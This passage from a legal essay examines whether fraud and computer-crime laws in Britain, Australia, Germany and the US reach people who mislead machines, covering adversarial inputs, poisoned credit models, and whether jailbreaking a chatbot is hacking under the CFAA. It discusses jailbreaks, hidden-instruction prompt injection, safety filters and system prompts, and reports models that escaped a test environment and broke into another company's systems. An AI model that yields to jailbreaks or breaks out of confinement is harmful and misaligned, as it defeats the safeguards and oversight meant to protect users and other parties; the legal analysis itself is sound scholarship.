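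The old offences also required somebody to hand over property, provide a service or confer some other benefit because of the deception. A ministerial statement in Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, announced that under the new law the defendant would not have to obtain any gain. The Act thus turned a result crime into a conduct crime with an ulterior intent.

It no longer matters whether the recipient believes the lie. In the Home Office's example, a person who dishonestly misuses a credit card in a shop commits fraud when he presents the card, whether or not the merchant believes him. Under the old law, courts had treated merchants as deceived even when they had no interest in whether the customer had authority to use the card, which many lawyers found artificial. Parliament solved both this problem and the problem of mindless machines by no longer requiring anyone to be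 deceived.

Section 2 is a fairly narrow purpose rule, because "gain" and "loss" mean gain or loss in money or other property. It would cover the people who wore masks to claim unemployment benefits in someone else's name, but not the woman who wears makeup to stop a shop's cameras from identifying her, because she is not trying to get anyone's money.

The rule is broad in another respect. The criminal lawyer David Ormerod asked in the title of a 2007 article whether the Act had criminalised lying. A jobseeker who exaggerates her experience commits the section 2 offence even if she doesn't get the job, if a jury considers her dishonest. When Parliament passed the Act, a defendant was dishonest only if he realised that ordinary people would think so. The UK Supreme Court rejected that requirement in 2017, in a case about the gambler Phil Ivey. He had won £7.7 million by getting a croupier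 to turn certain cards round so that he could recognise them from their backs, which he sincerely regarded as legitimate play. The Court of Appeal confirmed in 2020 that the new test applies in criminal trials. Someone who thinks it is legitimate to beat an algorithm can therefore be guilty if ordinary people would consider his conduct dishonest, although the jury must still consider what he believed about the facts.

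The Act also contains a result crime. Section 11 punishes obtaining a service by any dishonest act with intent to avoid paying for it, and the offender must actually get the service. The method is irrelevant, in line with the Law Commission's reasoning about the screwdriver, and the Home Office notes mention both entering false card details on a website and climbing a wall to watch football.

Two more offences cover possessing any article for use in fraud, and making or supplying one knowing that it is designed for fraud. "Article" includes programs and data, so a seller of software that generates fake payslips to suit a particular lender's model could face up to ten years in prison even if nobody has yet used it to apply for a loan.

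### Australia and Germany

Section 133.1 of Australia's federal Criminal Code extends the word "deception" to conduct by a person that causes a computer, machine or electronic device to make a response that the person is not authorised to cause. The definition does not require a false statement. It could cover the false coin, the tilted pinball machine and the ten shifted numbers, if the person had no authority to cause the response.

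It is hard to say who gives that authority. If it comes from the operator's terms, a company can widen the reach of the criminal law by rewriting them. Two other requirements limit this danger. The offences that use the definition generally require the defendant to obtain property or a financial advantage, so an unauthorised response alone is not enough. The defendant must also be dishonest, and the Code still requires, as Britain no longer does, that the defendant knew ordinary people would consider the conduct dishonest. The federal offences of obtaining by deception protect government bodies. Deceiving a private lender usually falls under state law, and New South Wales defines deception in almost the same way.

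German law had the same gap as English law, because the ordinary offence of fraud, section 263 of its criminal code, requires a person to make a mistake and to dispose of property as a result. In 1986 the legislature added section 263a, on computer fraud. It replaces the mistaken person with a data-processing operation and lists four ways of influencing its result:

- setting up the program incorrectly
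- using incorrect or incomplete data
- using data without authorisation
- influencing the process in some other unauthorised way

The influence must damage somebody's assets, and the offender must intend an unlawful gain. The maximum sentence is normally five years, and attempts are punishable.

The fourth method covers much more than lying. In 1994 the Federal Court of Justice considered a gambler who had emptied a slot machine by using illegally obtained knowledge of its program to work out when to press a button. Any player could have pressed the button as he did, and he told the machine nothing false, but the court held that this was computer fraud. The case is close to that of an attacker who studies a model and then chooses an input that produces the answer he wants.

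The word "unauthorised" has caused trouble in Germany, as it could in Australia. To keep the offence from covering every breach of contract, German courts often ask whether the same behaviour would have deceived a person in the machine's place, such as a bank clerk. This test reintroduces a hypothetical human mind into an offence from which the legislature had removed the real one. It works reasonably well for stolen bank cards but badly for adversarial inputs, because a pattern tuned to a network's weights might mean nothing to a clerk.

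### Loss and lies in American fraud law

Federal prosecutors in the United States mostly rely on the wire fraud statute, which prohibits using electronic communications to carry out a scheme to defraud or to obtain money or property by false pretences. *Defrauding a machine* found no American case on whether a computer can be defrauded, and suggests that this kind of wording is the reason. Mail fraud, the older model for such laws, is complete once the offender posts a letter as part of the scheme, even if the victim never reads it. The law punishes the scheme, and an offender who targets a computer usually wants the money of a person or company behind it.

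In May 2025 the Supreme Court settled a question about loss in *Kousisis v. United States*. A painting company had won contracts from Pennsylvania's transport department for work on a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia. The contracts required it to buy some supplies from a disadvantaged business. The company claimed to be doing so, but the business merely passed along invoices and payments for a fee. The painting was satisfactory, so the defendants argued that the state had received what it paid for.

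The Court upheld the convictions. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion held that a person who uses a material lie to induce someone into a transaction can be guilty of wire fraud without intending to cause economic loss. "Material" roughly means important enough to affect the decision. A material lie told to obtain money is enough, which brings American law close to section 2 of the Fraud Act.

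The next day, a court ruled in a case with a huge loss but no proven lie. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg had traded on Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency platform where software approves loans automatically. He opened two accounts and used one to sell the other a large number of contracts whose value depended on the price of a token called MNGO. He then bought MNGO on several exchanges, which multiplied its price within an hour. One account now appeared extremely valuable, so the software let him borrow against it, and he withdrew about $110 million in cryptocurrency that other users had deposited.

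A jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024 of wire fraud, commodities fraud and commodities manipulation. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted him of wire fraud and vacated the other two convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district. Prosecutors had argued that Eisenberg committed wire fraud by falsely representing the value of his collateral and his intention to repay. The judge found too little evidence of any false statement, because the platform had no rules or instructions that would have made Eisenberg's use of the borrowing function a statement about either.

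Under the ruling, a person who presses a button marked "borrow" makes no promise unless something in the setting gives the act that meaning. The ruling doesn't mean that software cannot be lied to, or that Eisenberg's trading was lawful. A bank that asks for an applicant's income on a form and requires a signature is in a much stronger position than Mango Markets was. The ruling came from a trial court, so other courts do not have to follow it.

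The question is harder in the prosecution of the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, because their alleged victims were using trading bots to try to exploit other people. The bots watched for pending purchases on the Ethereum network, bought the same token first and resold it after the purchase raised the price. According to the indictment, the brothers offered the bots bait transactions in April 2023. They also ran validators, which are computers that take turns adding a block of transactions to the network's record. On their turn, they sent an invalid signature to an intermediary called a relay, which released the contents of the block too early. The brothers then rearranged the transactions so that the bots bought nearly worthless tokens from them, and made about $25 million in some twelve seconds.

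The bait resembles a bluff in a card game, because the bots' owners had chosen to bet on strangers' transactions. The invalid signature is closer to a lie, because the relay used signatures to check that a validator had committed to a block. The defence called the whole operation a trading strategy. The jury could not agree, and the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025. Prosecutors asked for a second trial.

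### One loan application under four laws

Suppose Nadia applies for a loan of 20,000 from a bank whose model approves or rejects applications without human review. She earns 30,000 a year and enters 60,000. In different versions of this example, she defaults, repays everything with interest or never gets the loan.

In a further version, every answer she gives is true, but she has run several hundred queries through the bank's free quote tool and found a way to word the loan's purpose that raises her score enough for approval. A human clerk would attach no importance to this wording.

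The table assumes that a court would find her dishonest wherever the offence requires it.

| | False salary, she defaults | False salary, she repays | False salary, bank refuses | True answers, tuned wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Fraud Act, section 2 | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Australian definition, as in New South Wales | Guilty | Guilty | Attempt | Depends on authorisation |
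| German section 263a | Guilty if the payout caused a loss | Guilty if the payout caused a loss | Attempt if she accepted that the bank might lose | Unsettled, and requires a loss |
| US wire fraud | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Probably not guilty |

Under the old English law she would have committed no deception offence in any version.

The three versions with a false salary differ most in Germany. Courts there assess the bank's position when it pays out. If Nadia's real income makes her promise to repay 20,000 worth only 16,000, the bank has lost 4,000 at that moment, and her later repayments don't undo the offence. If she has ample savings and the promise is worth the full 20,000, there is no loss and no completed computer fraud, even though she lied. Germany's Constitutional Court expects judges to put a figure on such losses, so a trial may require expert evidence on credit risk. A British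 or American court could convict her without that calculation.

Germany and the United States have stricter rules for loans. Section 265b of the German code punishes certain false statements in applications for business credit even if the lender pays nothing. An American statute forbids knowingly making a false statement to influence a federally insured bank's loan decision, and the Supreme Court held in 1997 that the statement need not be material. These offences are close to technique rules. They are easier to defend than a general ban on misleading machines, because loan applicants know that the bank is asking for the truth and have little legitimate reason to lie.

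The tuned wording is harder to classify. Under section 2(5) of the Fraud Act, Nadia can make a representation to a device, but the section doesn't define "misleading" for cases where only a device would be misled. A prosecutor could argue that she falsely presented herself as a better risk. She would answer that she told the bank the truth and the bank scored it inaccurately. She would have much the same answer under American law, unless a court found an implied statement in the way she applied.

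In Germany a court might compare her with the slot-machine gambler, although she learned how the model behaved from a tool the bank had offered to the public. In Australia the outcome could depend on the tool's terms. If they allowed unlimited quotes, she could say that the bank had authorised the response she obtained. If they limited each customer to one quote and prohibited testing, a prosecutor would have a much better case, even though she had entered the same true sentence in the same box.

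## Does computer crime law punish the trick or the damage?

Fraud law covers people who mislead a machine for money. But the founder who alters stop signs wants to hurt a rival, and the woman who wears makeup to fool cameras wants privacy. To charge either of them for what they did to the machine, a prosecutor would turn to the computer crime statutes.

The main American one is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. According to popular lore, which Calo and colleagues repeat, it began when President Reagan saw *WarGames*, a film about a teenager who gets into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The Act is now section 1030 of the criminal title of the U.S. Code, and two of its offences matter most here:

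- Under paragraph (a)(2), a person must not intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or exceed the access he has, and thereby obtain information. The usual maximum is one year in prison, or five if he did it for gain or to further another crime.
- Under paragraph (a)(5)(A), a person must not knowingly transmit "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally cause damage without authorisation. He need not access anything. "Damage" covers anything that makes data, programs or systems less sound or less available.

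Both apply to "protected" computers, which include any computer used in interstate commerce or communication. An internet-connected phone or driverless car almost certainly qualifies.

### Which gate does a misleading input pass?

The Supreme Court narrowed (a)(2) in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant with a valid login to a database of licence plates, looked up a plate for money, although his department allowed searches only for police work. Six of the nine justices held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, as the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains. He had access to the database, and his improper motive did not change that. The majority called its test a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, in which a person either can or cannot enter a computer, or a particular area of it such as a folder. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, comparing Van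 Buren to someone who has permission to enter land for one purpose and uses it for another, which can be trespass.

Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work the majority cited five times, summarized the test in the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* as requiring an offender to bypass a gate that is down.

A doctored stop sign doesn't bypass a gate. The founder never logs in to the car or reads anything stored in it, and the car's camera would have photographed the sign anyway. Makeup that confuses a shop's camera doesn't bypass a gate either. But if the same makeup unlocks another woman's phone, the recognition system is the gate, and fooling it is much like typing a stolen password. The access test therefore depends on what the misled system was protecting. Under that test, the privacy-minded woman commits no offence, as most people would want, but neither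 does the founder, even if somebody dies at the junction.

In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies do too. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an employee who plays solitaire at work. He commits no offence if he breaks a rule that limits the computer to business use, but he might if the rule forbids opening the games folder at all.

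An earlier prosecution shows the danger of treating written rules as limits on access to a computer. Lori Drew opened a MySpace account in the name of an invented teenage boy and used it to flirt with a thirteen-year-old girl and then cruelly reject her. The girl killed herself. Although the harm was terrible, prosecutors based their computer crime charge on a trivial trick, giving false information at sign-up, which MySpace's terms prohibited but a great many harmless users also did. The judge threw out the conviction because he thought an offence based on breaking terms of service was too vague.

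Even if written terms alone can make access unauthorized, a term such as "do not submit misleading inputs" would probably not do so after *Van Buren*, because it limits how people use a system, not which parts they may access. A chatbot's terms against jailbreaking raise the same problem.

### The poker machine and the police radio

John Kane played so much video poker that he discovered a fault in the machines. He played at the lowest stake until he won a large prize, in one case $820. After a particular series of game changes and payments, he could raise the stake tenfold and return to the winning hand, and the machine paid the prize again at the higher stake, in that case $8,200. Orrick's *Let the Chips Fall Where They May* (2013) describes how Kane and a friend, Andre Nestor, used this fault in casinos in Nevada and Pennsylvania. They took hundreds of thousands of dollars without tampering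 with any machine. Prosecutors charged them with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and with exceeding authorised access in order to defraud, an offence under paragraph (a)(4).

The prosecutors argued that the casinos had authorised the men to play but not to produce false payouts. In October 2012 a magistrate judge recommended dismissing the computer crime charge, reasoning that gamblers agree to no terms of use and that the software itself enforces the limits of play. The magistrate also found that a stand-alone poker machine was not a protected computer, though Calo and colleagues report the opposite. *United States v. Kane* is weak authority on both points. Proskauer's *No Expansion of CFAA Liability for Monetary Exploit of Software Bug* (2013) recounts that the government dropped the computer crime charge before the district judge ruled on it, and later abandoned the rest of the case.

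Kane's defence was that he had played by the rules the machine imposed. The law professor James Grimmelmann argues in *Computer Crime Law Goes to the Casino* (2013), a post on his blog The Laboratorium, that this reasoning would mean nobody could ever exceed authorised access, because a program would authorise whatever it allowed. He discusses an Australian named Kennison, who closed his bank account, kept the card and withdrew 200 dollars from a cash machine that was offline. The bank had programmed the machine, when offline, to pay anyone with a card and the right number, so Kennison argued that the bank had consented. The High Court of Australia held that a machine could not give the bank's consent.

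Grimmelmann concludes that a court has to ask what a reasonable user would have understood the programmer to permit. In his view, the difference between a bug and a feature is a social fact that nobody can determine by reading the code. Casinos, for instance, regret letting card counters play blackjack, but counting cards in one's head is legal.

Machine learning makes this inquiry harder. Somebody at the poker company wrote the code that paid Kane twice, however carelessly, but the rule that turns a doctored stop sign into a speed limit came from training. A court could still ask what the carmaker evidently wanted, and for a stop sign the answer is obvious. It is much less obvious what the operator of a credit model wanted if it invited the public to submit anything.

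A prosecutor in the founder's case would rely on a different precedent. In 2003 Rajib Mitra, a business student in Madison, Wisconsin, attacked the radio system that the city's police, fire and ambulance crews used. A computer assigned their conversations to free channels, using data from a control channel. On Halloween, with at least 50,000 visitors in the city, Mitra swamped the control channel with a powerful signal, so the crews could not coordinate. Eleven days later he sent signals that made the system keep channels open, and added sounds such as a woman's moan to the end of official messages. A jury convicted him under (a)(5), and the judge sentenced him to eight years.

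Judge Frank Easterbrook upheld the conviction in *United States v. Mitra* (2005). He reasoned that Mitra's signals and the moans were both "information", and that the signals had impaired the availability of the system while the moans had impaired the integrity of the official communications. Mitra objected that Congress could not have had such conduct in mind. Easterbrook replied that legislators write general statutes because they cannot imagine every new device, and that "the effective scope of the statute grows" as devices gain built-in intelligence.

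That reasoning suits a driverless car case well. But Mitra had conceded that the words of the statute covered him if the court read them as the prosecution did. The founder's lawyers would certainly argue for a narrower meaning of "information" or "damage", which nobody did in Mitra's case.

*Kane* and *Mitra* reached different results but are consistent, because Kane's charge required access beyond what the casino had authorised and Mitra's did not. Calo and colleagues note that courts have also found damage under (a)(5) when people flooded a business with phone calls and emails. Anyone may call a company's published number, so it is no defence that the channel was open to the public. In those cases, however, the victims lost the use of their systems, whereas a misled detector keeps running but gives a wrong answer.

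### Five invented cases

Calo and colleagues apply the Act to five hypothetical cases. Three are already familiar: the doctored stop sign, the shoplifter's makeup and the teenagers' skateboarding pictures.

In the fourth, a man who has abused his former partner buys an advertisement on local television where he thinks she now lives. It contains a sound that no person would recognise as speech but that makes her voice assistant post her location on social media. In the fifth, a European drug company releases a model to help doctors choose doses. An employee in the United States with access to the model uses an algorithm to reconstruct the patient records used to train it.

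They find something to say on both sides of each.

| Case | Why the Act might apply | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Sound in an advertisement | The sound is a "command" to her device, and violence may follow | He used voice control, an authorised way of operating the device, and the harm is to a person |
| Doctored stop sign | The sign sends "information" to the car and endangers the public | Altering a scene is unlike sending code or flooding a server |
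| Shoplifter's makeup | She sends the camera false information so that she can steal | As with the sign, and she may do what she likes with her own face |
| Poisoned credit model | The teenagers planted a false link between skateboarding and creditworthiness | They used the rating tool as the lender had built it, as Kane used the poker machine |
| Reconstructed patient records | The company never meant the model to reveal them | He had access to the model and only queried it in a surprising way |

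Calo and colleagues add that the Act would almost certainly apply if the first two offenders had caused the same harm by breaking into the phone or the car and altering its software.

The employee's case fits (a)(2) most easily, although the paper appeared three years before *Van Buren*. The statute defines exceeding authorised access as using one's access to obtain information "in the computer" that one is not entitled to obtain. The patient records match that description better than anything in the other four cases. His lawyers would reply that no barrier blocked his access to the records, because training had dispersed traces of them through the same weights that he was allowed to query.

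For the other four, the hard question is what counts as "damage". In the ten-number classifier described earlier, the attacker changed only the input. The weights stayed the same and the program did its arithmetic correctly, so it is hard to call the program impaired. But its output was false, and the moans in *Mitra* impaired the integrity of messages without breaking the radio. Data poisoning is a stronger case of damage because it changes the weights, and the model goes on misjudging honest applicants afterwards. The teenagers' best argument is therefore that the lender authorised their ratings by asking the public for them.

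The law is unsatisfactory whether or not misleading a model counts as damage. If it does not count, the founder commits no offence under (a)(5), even if his signs kill people, and prosecutors have to use the ordinary law of homicide. If it does, anyone who intends to fool a detector intends to cause damage. The woman who wears makeup for privacy would then be guilty too, unless her lawyers could show that a face is not a "transmission". Calo and colleagues worry that a judge who had convicted someone like the founder because the facts were frightening would struggle to acquit someone like her.

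Congress has since made this worse by making harm affect only the sentence. When Mitra was tried, prosecutors had to prove one of several listed consequences, such as a loss of $5,000, an injury or a threat to public safety. Easterbrook cited that requirement as one reason the statute would not apply to people who trip over a wireless base station. Now an offender under (a)(5)(A) faces up to one year in prison without a listed consequence and up to ten years with one. The maximum rises to twenty years if he recklessly causes serious injury and to life if he recklessly causes death.

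On the broad reading, the paragraph is a technique rule whose penalties depend on harm. The woman could face up to a year in prison in most places. At an airport she could face up to ten, because damage to a government computer used for national security is one of the listed harms. Calo and colleagues give the example of makeup worn to defeat the screening agency's cameras. The Act also punishes attempts, so they ask whether someone who wears such makeup all day is attempting an offence in front of every camera, and whether someone who doctors a sign is attacking every car that passes, including those with human drivers.

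### Britain's ladder

Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, which Parliament passed after the Prestel case, now has four main offences. Each requires the offender to know that what he is doing, or the access he wants, is unauthorised.

| Section | What the offender must do | What he must intend or risk | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cause a computer to perform any function | Intends to get access to a program or data | 2 years |
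| 2 | The same | Also intends to commit or assist a serious further offence | 5 years |
| 3 | Any unauthorised act in relation to a computer | Intends to impair a computer, a program or the reliability of data, or is reckless about it | 10 years |
| 3ZA | An unauthorised act that causes serious damage or a significant risk of it | Intends serious damage, or is reckless about it | 14 years, or life if the damage or risk is to life, health or national security |

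The least serious offence comes close to punishing the technique alone. Section 2 also requires intent to commit a further offence. Section 3ZA, added in 2015, covers both causing harm and creating a risk of it.

Section 1 sets a very low threshold. Wilson (2019), in *Computer (Mis)use and the Law*, points out that it punishes causing a computer to perform a function rather than obtaining access, so a person who types one guess at a stranger's password has done enough, even if the guess is wrong. Whether access is unauthorised depends on the owner's consent, and Wilson objects that owners can set the limits in their terms of service, which makes a breach of contract a crime merely because it involved a computer.

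Section 3 fits adversarial inputs better than the American word "damage" because it mentions impairing the operation of a program or the reliability of data. The founder wants the detector to fail and knows that his competitor has not agreed. His lawyers could argue that painting a sign is not an act "in relation to a computer". If that argument fails for him, it probably also fails for the woman with the makeup, who also wants a program to fail and knows that the shop would object. She has endangered nobody, but she could in theory face ten years in prison, because the section does not require danger or even that the makeup works.

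The woman could argue that a shop that films its customers consents to some of them wearing makeup, but an English court has held that this kind of consent has limits. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent about five million emails to a company that had dismissed him. He argued that a company with an email address consents to receiving email. The court held that the consent did not cover messages meant to disrupt the company's system. By the same reasoning, a carmaker accepts that its cameras will see murals and printed T-shirts, but not patterns designed to blind them. Considering purpose in this way helps an artist whose mural confuses a car by accident, but not the woman, because she intends to defeat the camera.

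Section 3ZA does separate the two cases. Serious damage includes loss of life, injury and disruption of transport, and makeup is unlikely to cause any of these. The section also comes close to Schulhofer's view of luck. Only Dana's sign killed anyone, but if she and Karl just wanted to film confused cars, both could face life imprisonment under section 3ZA, provided that the risk at Karl's junction was significant. Under the American Act, read broadly, Dana could face life imprisonment and Karl no more than ten years.

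However, each of these offences, including the section 3ZA offence for serious damage, requires an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, or an attempt to get access to one. If a court decided that altering a road sign is neither, the founder would be outside both section 1 and section 3ZA, however much harm resulted at the junction.

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty that Britain and the United States have joined, makes a similar division between access and interference. One article requires states to criminalise access to any part of a computer system "without right". Calo and colleagues cite it as a sign that the American view of hacking as breaking in is shared internationally. Two others cover interference with data (damaging, deleting, altering or suppressing it) and with systems (seriously hindering their working). For the data offence, states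 may punish the act itself or only cases that result in serious harm. The system offence lists "inputting" data as one method. That could cover uploading a misleading file to a model, but putting a sticker on a stop sign is harder to describe as inputting data.

### AI as the tool and AI as the target

The most recent American initiative is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cites section 1030 and the identity fraud and wire fraud statutes. It creates no new offence and does not mention people who mislead an AI.

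The two groups can still overlap. Suppose the founder uses a machine learning model to search for the pattern that will defeat his competitor's detector. If a court accepts that a misled detector is a damaged computer, his case is a federal priority because he used AI. It would not be a priority if he had achieved the same result by hand with black tape.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, taking about 17,000 actions in under two days. The lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company which disables a model's safeguards and leaves it a route to the internet could be liable under (a)(5)(B), which punishes recklessly causing damage. But that paragraph also requires the offender to have accessed the computer intentionally, which is hard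 to show against a company that thought its model was confined. Cohen and colleagues wrote on 3 August that no court had ruled on how the Act applies to frontier AI models.

The next day, the federal appeals court for the western states decided *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a case about an AI agent. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon objected, and in March a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop. She found that Perplexity probably needed permission from Amazon as well as from the customer, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). The appeals court lifted the order. It held that, on the facts before it, the user rather than the AI tool accesses the website, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

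Nobody had misled the assistant in that case, and no court appears to have applied the Act to a person who misled a model without breaking in. After this ruling, such a dispute might begin with the question of who accessed Amazon. If the user accesses it when the assistant does as she asks, a court will have to decide who accesses it when a stranger's hidden instruction makes the assistant order something she never wanted.

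## Is jailbreaking a chatbot wrong in itself?

Owen pays for a chatbot that its developer has set to refuse insults about real people and requests for malicious software. He words a request to jailbreak it and get a rude limerick about his boss, then uses the same wording to get a program that locks other people's files until they pay a ransom. A rule against the technique makes him guilty both times. A rule based on harm doesn't apply to the limerick, but it also doesn't apply to the program until somebody's files have been locked.

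American law may already contain the technique rule. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, an essay by a law professor at the University of Arkansas, argues that a jailbreak is hacking under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He calls it "prompt injection", a term that other writers also use for hidden instructions. His argument has three main steps:

- A chatbot's restrictions are code, so a user who bypasses them has gone through a gate that was down, which is the test the Supreme Court set in *Van Buren*.
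- The chatbot's answer is "information" that the user obtains from a protected computer, even though the model composed it on the spot instead of fetching it from storage.
- The user acts intentionally, as the wording of the prompt will often show.

He supports the first step by comparing jailbreaks to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands where a website expects ordinary text, and the database runs them. The essay describes a jailbreak as access without authorisation. Kilovaty (2025), in *Hacking Generative AI*, describes it as access in excess of authorisation, which fits Owen's case better because Owen has an account. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) calls the Act's application to attacks on AI "a significant open question".

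### Is a refusal a locked door?

Kilovaty himself raises the main difficulty, which is Orin Kerr's view that bypassing code is a crime only if the code is a "real barrier" and not just a "speed bump". A password is a real barrier, but a box that asks visitors to confirm they are over eighteen is a speed bump, because it slows people down without keeping anyone out.

A chatbot's restrictions can't be dismissed as speed bumps just because people often get past them. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* quotes OpenAI's own view that prompt injection is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'", but someone who picks a weak lock to steal a television is still a burglar. If the strength of the code were decisive, Owen's guilt would depend on which company's chatbot he used, and it could change when the company released an update. Kilovaty asks how strong the code would have to be, but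 doesn't find an answer.

It seems more useful to distinguish barriers that check who the user is, such as passwords, from those that check what the user requests, as content restrictions usually do. Owen is in much the same position as the police sergeant who won in *Van Buren*, since each was allowed to use a system, but not for the purpose he had in mind.

That answer doesn't cover every system, because a chatbot's "restrictions" can be several different things. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024) describes what typically happens to a prompt. It passes through a safety filter, and the application then combines it with a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the user doesn't see. The model's answer then passes through another filter. Many models are also trained to refuse certain requests.

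The filters are separate programs, and they fit Kilovaty's description of code that marks out what is permissible. A learned refusal fits it badly because no line of code lists the forbidden subjects, and the weights that produce the refusal also produce the model's other answers. A system prompt differs from both because it consists of ordinary sentences that the model usually follows.

Some filters do distinguish between people. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over misuse of its AI service, describes a filter that sorts prompts and answers into four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and four levels of severity. Only customers Microsoft has approved get full control over it. An unapproved customer who got round this filter would look more like an employee who had opened a folder reserved for managers, and Kilovaty's argument is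 strongest here. But any developer could then invoke the criminal law by setting up an approval scheme, even if its filter blocked only harmless content.

### What has the user got into?

*Van Buren* also requires that a person with some access obtain information from an area of the computer that is off limits to him. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar think this requirement would decide most cases, and that Kilovaty doesn't examine it closely enough. It isn't obvious that a language model has areas. A court could treat the box where the user types, the system prompt and the model as three areas, or as a single system that Owen has paid to use.

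Albert and colleagues find support for two readings in the Court's opinion. Some passages suggest that the offender has to enter the forbidden area. On that reading, a user who gets a model to reveal private training data has not done that. He is like a thief who stands outside a closed door and tricks someone inside into telling him a secret. Other passages suggest that obtaining information located in a forbidden area is enough, however the offender does it. The thief at the door would then be guilty, and a simple content filter might be enough to put the information off limits.

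They conclude that the case for liability is reasonable but not definitive. They are much more confident that someone is liable if he has no right to use the model at all, for example because he logged in with another person's password. He has gained access without permission before he enters a prompt, so any information he gets completes the offence.

The comparison with SQL injection works for only some jailbreaks. In the usual database attack, the attacker reaches existing records, often about other people, by giving the database commands that the website never invited him to give. If Owen gets a chatbot to repeat a patient's details from its training data, the result is similar. But nobody stored the limerick anywhere, and people are supposed to give a chatbot instructions. British government guidance, *AI Insights* (2026), describes prompt injection as an attempt to gain unauthorised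 access to "data or behaviour". Engineers may find the idea of access to behaviour useful, but the American offence is about obtaining information.

Kilovaty is probably right that freshly composed text can be information. Courts have read the word broadly, and Albert and colleagues note that just observing data is likely to be enough. But this does little for Kilovaty's argument, because a chatbot's permitted answers are information too. Whether Owen committed a crime still depends on whether he accessed a system, or part of one, that was off limits to him.

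State law may require less for a conviction. In *Virginia Supreme Court Expands Computer Crime Law*, Geiger and Chopra report a November 2024 decision that, in their view, turns any unauthorised use of a computer into a hacking crime in Virginia. The case they describe involved a bank customer named Wallace, who had paid forged cheques into a cash machine. A lower court overturned her conviction for computer fraud because, as a customer, she was allowed to use the machine. The dissenting judges replied that she knew, or should have known, that the permission did not cover this. If that is the test, a subscriber who knowingly goes beyond what a chatbot's developer allows has also used it without authority, and *Van Buren* doesn't help him, because it interprets only the federal Act.

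### Good motives, damage and plain English

Kilovaty's point about intent is the easiest to accept. Liability under the Act depends on whether the user meant to get access, not why. But Albert and colleagues point out that a researcher who tests a model without permission in order to report its faults would therefore be as guilty as someone who wants to exploit them. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but it could change that policy.

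Prosecutors could try the Act's damage offence, which doesn't depend on areas or gates. Albert and colleagues think it fits badly when a jailbreak only produces text, because courts have generally held that disclosing information, even confidential information, is not damage. They think damage is more likely if the prompt interrupts the service or makes the model give false or biased answers to other users, and Owen's limerick does neither.

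The researchers also discuss a free speech defence. Jailbreaks are often in plain English, and a law that punishes people for English sentences is open to challenge under the First Amendment. The nearest precedent is a 2008 dispute in which Boston's transit authority tried to stop students from giving a talk on how to ride the subway for free. It argued that the talk would transmit "information" that could damage its computers. At a hearing, the judge suggested that the word has a narrower, more technical meaning in the Act because it appears beside "program", "code" and "command". The case ended before he could explain this in a written opinion. A prosecutor would answer that Owen was operating a machine rather than communicating with anyone, and courts do allow tighter restrictions on code when the restrictions target what the code does.

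### From the trick to the text

In the essay, Kilovaty concedes that the line between a barrier and a speed bump is hard to apply to generative AI, and that the law may need a new approach based more on the user's mental state and on what the model produced. He writes that the nature of content such as malicious code, deepfake pornography and sexual images of children matters more than whether the system's code was a good enough barrier. In the later article, he proposes ways to separate serious manipulation from the rest, so that prosecutors would pursue only a limited set of harmful and dangerous cases.

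The argument began with the claim that bypassing a restriction is a trespass whatever the trespasser finds inside, but now whether he should be prosecuted depends on what he finds. So Kilovaty doesn't seem to think the bypass alone deserves punishment. His approach also leaves Owen technically guilty on Monday and dependent on a prosecutor's good sense not to charge him.

Companies may show less restraint. Albert and colleagues recount that when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with "deceptive prompts" that broke its terms of use. The newspaper was collecting evidence for its lawsuit. The Act allows private claims as well as prosecutions, so a broad definition of hacking would help AI companies sue people who investigate them.

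The Act's existing penalties don't sort the cases as Kilovaty would like. Obtaining information can be a felony if the information is worth more than $5,000. As he observes, that threshold measures value rather than danger. A customer list could easily meet it, while bomb-making instructions that anyone can find in a library might be worth nothing. But the higher maximum for furthering another crime would apply to Owen on Tuesday, if he planned to use the program, and not on Monday. Basing the penalty on his plans seems better than looking only at the text, since a security firm might want the same program to test its own defences.

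Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, would rather have legislatures distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones than leave it to developers' "private fiat", partly because companies also use their terms of use to hold back competitors. They doubt that many of these terms are enforceable, or that the Act gives AI companies much help in enforcing them. They admit that this leaves companies with fewer tools against misuse. A developer may forbid answers that would only embarrass the company, as well as dangerous ones such as bomb instructions.

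### What the lawsuits are about

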